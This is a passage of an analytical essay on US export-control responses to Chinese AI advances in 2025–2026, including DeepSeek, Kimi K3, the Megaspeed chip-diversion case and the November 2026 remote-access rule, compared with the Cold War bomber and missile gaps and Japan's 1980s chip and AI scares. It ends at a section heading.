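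The delay mattered in practice because of the January rule. To get case-by-case review, a seller has to show that no restriction on the buyer forbids the deal, and the buyer has to keep prohibited companies from using the chips remotely. Listing DeepSeek would have made it much harder for the company to obtain H200s or rent time on someone else's. While Commerce held back the decision, DeepSeek could still do both, at least in principle.

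### Why policy loosened after the alarm

Washington's response to DeepSeek gives little support to the view that scares supply a needed warning. If DeepSeek revealed a neglected weakness, it was either the gaps in the controls or the growing strength of Chinese competition. The government closed one gap by restricting sales of the H20 chip to China, but reopened it about three months later. It dropped the Diffusion Rule without replacing it. RAND had also asked for more staff and technical expertise at BIS, but by the summer of 2026 Reuters reported that many people saw the bureau as unable to act or issue new rules. Trump responded to Chinese competition mostly by telling US companies to try harder.

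The view that scares exaggerate threats explains the mood after DeepSeek's release better than it explains the policy. Investors overreacted, or at least changed their minds quickly, since Nvidia was worth more by that summer than before its shares fell. Hawley's bill was extreme, and it didn't pass. The main cost that Washington imposed after the scare was Nvidia's lost H20 sales, and officials soon reversed the decision that caused them. The policy response was small and brief compared with the alarm, so critics of threat inflation can't cite DeepSeek as a scare that led to an expensive mistake.

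The timing view explains the first months fairly well. The device bans reused the TikTok remedy, and restricting the H20 was an available next step after the restrictions on the A100, H100 and H800. But under this view, officials would tighten controls while attention lasted and then do little, which doesn't explain why they offered China a much better chip than the one they had just restricted.

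Trade diplomacy explains more of these decisions than any of the three views, though it combines two pressures. One is China's control of rare earths, which American carmakers, chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. This pressure fits the unpublished listings best. The last additions to the list came in October 2025. That month, Beijing announced a wide extension of its rare earth controls and then agreed to suspend it, while Washington postponed its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies. The officials who spoke to Reuters also said the motive was fear of Beijing's reaction. Rare earths probably influenced the decision on H20 sales too, as Lutnick acknowledged when he tied the sales to magnets.

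Chinese leverage explains the decision to allow H200 sales less well. The two governments had already made their truce by December, and it isn't clear how much Beijing wanted the chips. In August 2025, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Beijing had demanded those sales. Nvidia's lobbying is a better explanation. The company promised the president revenue for the Treasury and a market for an American company, and it argued that a ban would hurt US security by handing the Chinese market to Huawei.

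The strength of that argument depends on whether Huawei could have replaced Nvidia. In February 2025, RAND judged Huawei's chips uncompetitive and said they were falling further behind, with a gain of only 1.2 times between two generations while the leading companies were tripling performance. If RAND was right, refusing to sell H200s would have left Chinese developers with less computing power, at least for some time. Nvidia could reply that the extra demand would help Huawei improve. That may well be true over five or ten years, but showing how soon would require production figures from Huawei, and Nvidia had a financial interest in selling the chips.

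One way to separate the two pressures is to see what happens when they change. If fear over rare earths held back the listings, Commerce will probably publish them once American companies have other suppliers or the truce breaks down. If Nvidia's argument persuaded Trump, he will probably keep allowing H200 sales even when relations with Beijing are bad, and stop only if Nvidia loses influence or he decides the chips help China more than they help the United States.

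## What Washington did in 2026 after a new Chinese model and a chip-diversion case

On July 16, 2026, eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that early reports described as a rival to the leading American ones. On November 16, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on renting American chips to Chinese companies through data centers abroad. The department had left that gap open since May 2025, when it decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

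Those two dates are only weak evidence that K3 caused the rule. Between them, a scandal broke over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The government had also been promising a new rule for about a year and a half.

### Turning a feat into a leak

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in July of distilling American models and of using restricted American chips in Thailand. His allegations made a Chinese technical achievement look like a leak of American technology, and such leaks had led to new export controls before.

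The legal meaning of the allegation about Thailand depended on who owned the chips. A supplier already needed a license to send an advanced chip to a company headquartered in China, even if the chip was going to Thailand. But according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that its rules didn't cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014. So somebody had probably broken the law if Moonshot had obtained the chips through a Thai front company, but perhaps nobody had if a Thai data center owned them and rented time to Moonshot. BIS now takes a stricter view of some earlier deals of this kind, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

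Chip rules do even less about distillation, since a developer can collect a stronger model's answers from anywhere with an internet connection.

Axios reported that after K3's release officials were discussing restrictions, some of which dated from 2025. The most visible steps on Chinese models were milder. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which companies don't have to follow. In November two House committees published a long report.

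### What the House committees found

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released their joint report on November 20. They had begun the inquiry in April, three months before K3, so the scare over K3 can't have prompted it. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academics.

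The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price. They also concluded that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and that the models are becoming more dangerous in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

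Their most contentious finding is that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. They cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from those models. This is evidence of distillation, but it doesn't show how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require training a similar model without the American answers and seeing how much worse it performed.

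The committees also consulted American AI developers, which compete with the Chinese companies. In September, one such developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company already on the Entity List, could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no product to sell, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. That assessment makes the developer's claim more believable, although it isn't a comparison with Mythos.

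The committees' chairmen compared Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. "In each case, the warning came early," the chairmen wrote of Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese drone maker DJI, and they said the response came far too late. This history supports the claim that Washington neglects quiet warnings, but it is less helpful in choosing a remedy, because an AI model is harder to remove than a radio on a tower. As the chairmen pointed out, companies can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products.

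They also called recent attacks in South Korea an early warning. In late September and early October, hackers broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the hackers used a Chinese open-source tool for finding security holes, running on a DeepSeek model. The case is good evidence that criminals use Chinese models, but not that they need them, since other developers also publish capable ones.

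The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings, none of which mentions a ban. They wanted the United States to build an American alternative, find out which models organizations are running, share information about threats, punish illicit extraction, and agree on lasting rules with allies. The call for an American alternative follows from what the companies told them about price. It also suggests the committees did not expect businesses to give up Chinese models without a comparable replacement.

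### What officials already knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Under the BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014, that business was not clearly illegal. The more serious suspicion is that the chips themselves went to China in violation of export controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed for AI chips, some of which may have ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

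When the scandal broke in the autumn of 2026, officials had been suspicious for about two years, and the New York Times had reported on the American investigation in October 2025. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. Commerce agents also inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore authorities and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore's government separately confirmed that it had looked into possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

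In the second week of November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

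On November 23 Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Hours later, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had occurred.

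The listing is the clearest effect of the scandal. A committee of officials could have listed Megaspeed on grounds of risk at almost any time since 2025, but did so within two weeks of Huang's resignation. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia, according to the government, had decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, so it probably affected other suppliers more than it affected Nvidia.

### How the November rule works

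The remote access rule took effect on November 19. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), creates two main license requirements, one for certain data centers and one for certain countries.

A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because BIS still controls the chip rather than the rental, it can restrict cloud services without fully reversing its old position that renting out computing power is not an export. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had noted in August that people questioned whether Commerce had the authority for such a rule. The bill that passed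 the House in January would resolve that question by putting remote access itself under export controls.

The data-center requirement also applies when a center changes how it uses its chips. If a data center buys chips for European customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, it needs a license at that point. Centers that already had such customers have 90 days from the start of the rule, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Officials will review applications case by case. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok users.

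Suppliers also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Customers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS added that it might impose penalties, including import restrictions, on countries that tolerate evasion.

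Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. A data center can therefore provide the computing power of roughly 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a license. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in data centers that are linked to work as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit just by dividing the same system between two buildings.

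DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which match the H100 in speed. Their combined processing performance was about 32 million units, 2.7 times the limit. With 760 chips, roughly the most the limit would allow, V3's main training run would have taken about 146 days instead of 54.

The rule also has two less publicized parts. The first affects factories and packaging companies that make advanced chips, which already had to presume that a chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. BIS has now left them fewer ways to show otherwise. The second part formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. As the table shows, neither has much to do with Kimi K3 or Megaspeed.

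| Part of the November rule | What existed before July 2026 | Event it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| License for data centers serving Chinese companies | House-passed bill; remote-user checks in the January H200 rule | Both K3 and Megaspeed |
| License for chips sent to five countries | Worldwide license requirement in the Diffusion Rule | Megaspeed, and the K3 allegation about Thailand |
| Stricter checks by chip factories | Factory rule that followed the TSMC news of October 2024 | Neither |
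| Repeal of the Diffusion Rule | Announcement of May 2025 | Neither |

### A rule that kept almost arriving

By the spring of 2025, officials planned to replace the Diffusion Rule. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows federal rulemaking, quotes that spring's regulatory agenda, in which BIS promised a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026. In March the Commerce Department described a tiered licensing system for advanced chips, then withdrew it a little over a week later after American AI companies objected, as Tom's Hardware reported. The tiered system was probably the rule BIS had sent for review.

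Officials also addressed remote access in smaller ways. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the January rule on H200 sales already required safeguards against it. BIS guidance in May overlapped with part of the November rule. BIS called the data-center license "a logical extension of existing controls."

These earlier steps don't prove that the November text was ready. A streamlined framework for deploying technology abroad sounds like a plan to make exports easier, but the November rule mostly makes them harder. Even if the project was the same, its content may have changed a good deal between February and November.

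K3 could have caused that change. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group had been working on the rule in recent weeks. The renewed effort therefore came after K3's release and before the Megaspeed scandal. According to Tom's Hardware, the planned rule would target access through Singapore and Thailand. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand. The timing also fits the Congressional Research Service's view that a Chinese breakthrough prompted the administration to act.

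But other news could have had the same effect. In July, Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying documents, as part of a wider effort against alleged chip smuggling to China. The Justice Department was already investigating Megaspeed, so officials had a separate reason to worry about Singapore.

### Who wrote the rule, and when they released it

A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations was surprised that BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with the rule. Stan quotes the fellow as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The announcement came days after Treasury Secretary Bessent criticized Commerce over Megaspeed, so the credit may reflect a dispute between the two departments as much as how the work was divided.

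Before the October 2022 controls, the Treasury had opposed cutting China off from American chips. Its officials may have learned something from events before they helped write a stricter policy, but the simpler explanation is that a different president had appointed different people. A career official who had changed sides would be better evidence of learning.

The scandal may well have determined when the 132-page rule was released, but the rule was too long to have been drafted in the few days between Huang's resignation and its release. Around November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing the rule and that it could help the department answer its critics. Officials skipped the usual comment period, but this is weak evidence that they panicked, since BIS had also skipped it for the H200 rule in January.

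The rule's timing is better evidence that the scandal mattered. Commerce released it on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time that year. The administration had held back Entity List additions for fear of Beijing's reaction, so it would not normally have chosen that day. The Democrats' recent victory in the congressional elections added to the pressure, because it made hostile hearings more likely.

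Diplomacy still shaped other decisions that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) put off the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for another two months, until January 10, 2027. Suspending that rule had been part of the 2025 truce with China. Officials therefore kept a concession to Beijing while taking a step on chips that Beijing was likely to resent. The bargaining explanation predicts the first decision but doesn't easily account for the second, unless officials thought they could offer licenses under the new chip rule in later talks, which case-by-case review would allow.

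### When the surprise was American

Washington also reacted to a surprise from an American company in 2026, placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and then lifting them by July. The two House committees described Mythos Preview as a model "deemed too dangerous for general release" that spring.

The government can restrict access to such a model because its developer keeps the weights and can turn customers away. It had no comparable way to restrict Kimi K3 once Moonshot published the weights. The November rule tightened controls on chips but removed the Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights, a standing legal category for controlling advanced American models.

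### Which event moved policy?

Most of the rule's ideas probably came from earlier bills, drafts and regulations. K3 probably helped revive a project that industry had stopped in March, and the Megaspeed scandal probably led to its release in November. K3 seems to have had little effect on the Entity List decision on Megaspeed.

The scandal may have done more than bring the rule on remote access forward by a few weeks. Without it, the finished rule could have sat unpublished, as the decision to list DeepSeek had. In that case, the scandal would be a large part of why the rule exists, even though few of the rule's ideas came from it.

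K3's role is the least certain, because the evidence for it is mostly timing. Without K3, policymakers responding to the scandal would still have had a House-passed bill and the withdrawn March proposal to draw on, and Commerce might have produced something similar early in 2027.

Several government records could settle the matter:

- **The February and March 2026 drafts.** If they already included a license for data centers serving Chinese companies, K3 did not supply the idea.
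- **Any draft that officials showed to trade groups in September.** If it covered only Thailand and Singapore, something in the autumn persuaded them to add Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. If it listed all five countries and the same threshold, the scandal changed little except the date.
- **Treasury and National Security Council messages from July and August.** These would show when the two bodies took over the drafting and whether they cited K3, the smuggling cases or the investigation of Megaspeed.
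- **The Entity List committee's votes on Megaspeed.** An approval from before November would mean that the scandal released a decision officials had already made, while a first vote in November would mean that it produced one.

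## Were the feared gaps of the Cold War and the 1980s real?

The records that would explain the November 2026 rule are still closed, but the US government has released most of its secret estimates of Soviet strength in the 1950s, often with dissenting views included. We can therefore compare what officials feared with what they knew at the time and what the Soviet Union actually had. Japan's challenge in the 1980s is easier to check because much of it took place in an open market.

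### The bomber gap

At a 1955 air display in Moscow, the Soviets showed the M-4 Bison, a jet bomber that seemed nearly as capable as the American B-52. Apparently the same ten aircraft flew past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for planes out of service, estimated that the Soviets might have 40. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of these estimates.

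The table shows how many heavy bombers American intelligence expected the Soviets to have by about 1960. The first figure covers only jets, and the last two include tankers.

| Date of estimate | Soviet heavy bombers expected |
|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 by mid-1959 |
| May 1955 | 700 by 1960 |
| March 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| Later in 1956 | About 800 by mid-1960 |
| 1957 | 400–600 in 1960 |
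| 1958 | 100–200 in 1960 |

The trick with the ten Bisons can't explain all of the increase. The CIA (1955) forecast 700 bombers in May, including 300 turboprops of a kind the Soviets did not display until July. The analysts relied heavily on the belief that Soviet leaders were sure to build bombers, because they wanted to be able to strike America and did not yet have long-range missiles. The CIA (1956) put current strength at about 40 Bisons and 35 turboprop Bears. It still forecast 700 bombers, though it admitted that it lacked the intelligence to forecast the future force "with a confidence that satisfies us."

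Between June 20 and July 10, 1956, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, their photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* recounts that the pilots flew over nine long-range bomber bases without photographing a single Bison. That didn't prove the bomber factories were idle, and forecasts of the Soviet bomber force stayed too high until the end of 1957.

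US estimates of the Soviet bomber force fell because the Soviets repeatedly built fewer bombers than predicted. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, analysts counted 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears in service, when they had expected about 90 and 130 by mid-1957. The president's son John Eisenhower, a White House aide, summarized the next cut in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. Analysts now thought the Soviets had probably decided not to build up quickly with their existing models. The Soviets eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, roughly a quarter of the force that Washington had feared.

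### Why Sputnik's rocket was a poor weapon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which Americans called the SS-6. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* quotes a presidential aide who recalled that for Eisenhower the important thing about the satellite was "what it told us" about Soviet missiles.

The two Sputniks revealed a good deal about Soviet lifting power. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) used their weights to estimate that a similar rocket could carry a 2,000-pound warhead at least 3,800 nautical miles, and perhaps 6,000. The payload estimate was too low, since the SS-6 could carry a 6,000-pound warhead. The paper also warned that reaching orbit didn't prove accuracy, because a satellite can succeed in a slightly wrong orbit, while a missile that misses by 50 miles has failed.

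The satellites revealed even less about whether the Soviets could use the rocket in a war. One of its propellants was a supercold liquid that crews could not store in the missile for long, so they could not keep the missile ready to fire. It also needed enormous support facilities, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). These drawbacks matter little for space flight, where engineers can choose the launch date, and the SS-6 remained the main Soviet space rocket for years. As a weapon, it was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders decided to build very few and wait for a smaller missile, the SS-7, whose fuel could stay in its tanks.

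### Five hundred missiles and the Gaither report

The missile gap began with a CIA estimate in December 1957. The analysts expected the Soviets to have ten prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year later and 500 after two or at most three years. But they had chosen 500 "arbitrarily" to test whether the Soviet economy could afford such a force, and they had no evidence that the Soviets planned one. They didn't know which factories were making the missile. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff doubted that missile tests had begun, because he thought the first two launches, in August and September, had mainly been rehearsals for the satellites.

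A month earlier, the panel behind the Gaither report had given Eisenhower a more urgent warning. He had asked it how to protect civilians in a nuclear attack, and it decided that the best protection was a bomber force that could survive and retaliate. The Security Resources Panel (1957) concluded that the Soviets had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and that by 1959 their missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It wanted to raise the planned initial American force from 80 to 600 ICBMs and from 60 to 240 intermediate-range missiles. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Fallout shelters and other defenses would add $25 billion, at a time when the whole defense budget was $38 billion a year.

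The panel knew its evidence was weak and complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It had also noticed that the Soviets were building few bombers. This undercut the earlier alarm about bombers, but the panel took it as a sign that the Soviets were shifting their effort to long-range missiles. The panel was partly right. Moscow had turned to missiles, but most of the first ones it deployed could not reach America.

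Some of the panel's advice was good regardless of how many missiles the Soviets had. The panel wanted bomber crews to be able to take off within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning, which was worth doing because American bombers were already vulnerable to a surprise attack by Soviet aircraft. The case for 600 American missiles depended much more on the Soviets having hundreds of ICBMs.

### From what the Soviets could build to what they would build

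In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. That June, CIA analysts wrongly accepted this as fact. They had some reason to believe him, because their predecessors had found that Soviet announcements about missiles usually matched real achievements.

The first good reason to doubt the missile gap was the number of Soviet test flights. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When the experts met again in August, there had been only 15, so they concluded that the Soviet program was proceeding at a deliberate pace rather than a rushed one.

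The next major estimate, in February 1960, therefore covered what the Soviets would probably build, whereas earlier ones had covered what they could build. The change looked suspicious. In 1959 the secretary of defense had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor told Congress there was no gap, because analysts now considered Soviet intentions. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why "the yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles answered for the CIA that both better evidence and the new method had contributed to the change. The slow pace of Soviet testing supports his answer.

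The new method was still far from accurate. Analysts saw continued tests of the SS-6 and assumed that the Soviets would deploy it widely. They forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961, but the Soviets had four. The table, drawn from Parkinson and Potter and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives the successive forecasts for mid-1963, when the true number was 91.

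| Date of estimate | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | No separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | About 250 | No separate figure |

The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of August 1960 had 36 dissenting footnotes. It judged that the Soviets had probably begun producing ICBMs in quantity in early 1959, but reported "no direct evidence" of the rate. By April 1960 a working group had gone through about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four others as possible. One CIA analyst reckoned that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers. That many people would be hard to hide even in a closed country. The Air Force replied that the searchers were looking in the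 wrong places, and nobody could prove it wrong because much of the Soviet Union was still unphotographed.

Public debate made the numbers look worse. A CIA paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), later pointed out that politicians and journalists had compared the missiles the Soviets might have with those the United States planned to have. They were comparing a guess about the Soviets' maximum effort with the actual American budget.

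### How the photographs settled it

On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended the flights over their territory. In August, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported that the large Soviet missile force was a bluff, but that the country would eventually have many missiles. Analysts could not rely on one man's word, but his report fit the absence of launch sites.

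By September 1961 the analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where they thought ICBM sites were most likely. They assumed eight launchers to a complex, so a force of 200 would have needed about 25 complexes, and the photographs should have shown about a dozen. The analysts had found five they considered confirmed or possible. They cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, while the Air Force still put it at about 50.

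By then the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and perhaps had since 1959. But the same photographs confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. American analysts had estimated the shorter-range force fairly well, while politicians had argued mostly about ICBMs. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence, but their estimates were better than the Americans' on ICBMs and poor on shorter-range missiles, so analysts' assumptions mattered more than their access to secrets.

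It was reasonable to worry about Soviet missiles in late 1957, when the Soviet Union had just tested one and nobody could see its factories. By the spring of 1960, the slow pace of tests and the fruitless search for missile sites had made a force of hundreds unlikely. Anyone who still confidently cited the high figures during that year's election campaign was exaggerating, even before the first satellite photographs.

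### Japan's memory chips

In the 1980s Americans had two fears about Japanese computing, which people often combined into one. The first, which came true, was that Japan would take over the market for chips, especially dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which holds the data a computer is working on.

In the late 1970s American companies sold roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM. By the late 1980s they sold about a fifth, and Japanese companies sold about three-quarters. Intel, which first became known for memory chips, left the DRAM business in 1985. Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only major American companies still selling DRAM on the open market, though IBM made memory for its own computers.

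There had been good evidence of trouble years earlier. In 1980 Richard Anderson, an executive at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, reported that memory chips from the company's best American supplier failed several times as often as those from its worst Japanese supplier. As a customer, Hewlett-Packard had no obvious reason to flatter the Japanese. American chipmakers preferred to blame unfair trade. The Commerce Department later found that Japanese companies had sold chips below cost, which supported the chipmakers' complaint but didn't explain why the Japanese chips were more reliable.

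America really had lost the memory chip market, but many people also predicted that it would lose the rest of the chip industry and that its military would come to depend on Japan, and they were mostly wrong. The prediction seemed plausible because chipmakers developed their most advanced manufacturing methods on DRAM, and Japan did overtake the United States in total chip sales in the mid-1980s. But American companies concentrated on processors and other chips that depended more on design, and by 1993 they led again. Japan lost its own lead in memory to South Korea.

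### The Fifth Generation project

The other fear was that Japan would leap ahead in artificial intelligence. At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers presented a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and finally very dense chips. The new machines were meant to reason, talk with users in ordinary language, translate documents and give expert advice.

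The project began in 1982 at a new institute in Tokyo, with researchers on loan from the big electronics companies. They based it on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. For example, the computer can deduce that Anna is Carl's grandmother from a rule defining a grandmother and the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father. The planners hoped to reach between 100 million and 1 billion logical steps of this kind a second by having many processors work on a problem at once. Existing computers managed perhaps tens of thousands.

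In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan might dominate the most important industry of the future. They wanted a national center for this kind of research. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and he had helped found companies that sold them.

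By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built several parallel computers, the largest with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and a new programming language. The machines roughly reached the lower speed target, but almost nobody wanted to buy them. Ordinary processors had improved so fast that a standard workstation could run logic programs well and cost much less than special hardware. The new language also gave up some of the automatic search that had made logic programming attractive, because search was hard to divide among many processors.

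The worse problem was that AI needed knowledge more than it needed fast reasoning. People still had to write the rules, and they can't write down most of what they know about language or everyday life. AI later advanced mainly through programs that learned from large amounts of data. Japan came close to building what it had planned, but the plan relied on a mistaken theory of intelligence that many American experts shared.

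Washington and American industry responded to both fears. In 1982 computer and chip companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 the Pentagon began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on AI and advanced computers. Under the 1986 chip agreement, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling below cost and to open its market to foreign chips. In 1987 fourteen American companies founded Sematech to improve chip manufacturing, and the Pentagon paid about half of Sematech's costs.

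### "Computenik"

Japan caused another scare in 2002, when the Earth Simulator, a supercomputer NEC built for climate research, became the world's fastest computer. It performed about 36 trillion operations a second on the standard test, nearly five times the speed of the best American machine. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helped compile the world ranking, called it "Computenik," after Sputnik.

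Japan's lead in supercomputing was real, and anyone could check the scores, but it was narrow. The Earth Simulator used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once and are very good at simulating weather and oceans. American laboratories had mostly moved to large groups of cheaper, ordinary processors, which suited other work. In November 2004 IBM's Blue Gene/L took first place with about 71 trillion operations a second. IBM had announced the Blue Gene project in 1999, before the scare, so the scare can't have produced the idea for it.

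### Signs that were available at the time

Production was the best guide to whether a gap was real. Japanese factories were shipping memory chips by the million, while the alarm over bombers was based on ten aircraft, the missile gap on four launches and the panic over Japanese AI on a research plan. But evidence of production comes late. In 1957 the CIA estimated that a well-protected launch site would take 18 to 24 months to build, and the Soviets went from 4 launchers to 91 in the two years after mid-1961. A government that waited to count finished launchers might have had too little time to respond. Sometimes a prototype is enough evidence, as in 1949, when a single Soviet atomic test ended the American nuclear monopoly.

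Independent observation also helped show which alarms were justified. Hewlett-Packard's tests and the supercomputer ranking supported true alarms, and aerial photographs discredited two false ones. But direct observation can mislead when the rival controls what observers see, as at the Moscow air display. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* recommended collecting information from many independent sources so analysts could check each new claim against the others. Because coverage was incomplete in early 1960, finding no launch sites was only moderate evidence that none existed.

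Where there is a market, sales can help show whether a technology gap is real, because customers' choices are hard to fake for long. Computer makers bought Japanese memory chips, but hardly anyone bought the Fifth Generation machines. Sales figures don't help with missiles, though, and governments can distort them. In 1997 the United States put a 454 percent duty on NEC's supercomputers after an American research center had chosen one, so American sales could not show the NEC strength that surprised people five years later. Some people also misread market share, taking the American collapse in memory chips as a forecast for all chips.

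Whether the people giving a warning stood to gain from it was the least reliable sign of whether the warning was accurate. It fits the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles and made the highest estimates of both Soviet forces. Supporters of air power had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, seven years before the display in Moscow, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to make low estimates, and theirs were the closest to the truth. The State Department didn't buy missiles, yet in June 1961 it forecast 200 to 450 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, well above the CIA's forecast. And American chipmakers, who wanted protection from Japanese competitors, were telling the truth about how much of the memory market they had lost.

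## How far behind are Chinese AI models, and can one tell during a scare?

Careful estimates of how far Chinese AI models lag have ranged from about two months to ten, mostly because people count different things. The gap should still be far easier to measure than the missile gap was in 1957, when American analysts had no Soviet missile to examine, because anyone can test an AI model the same day a Chinese company publishes its weights.

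### Counting the months

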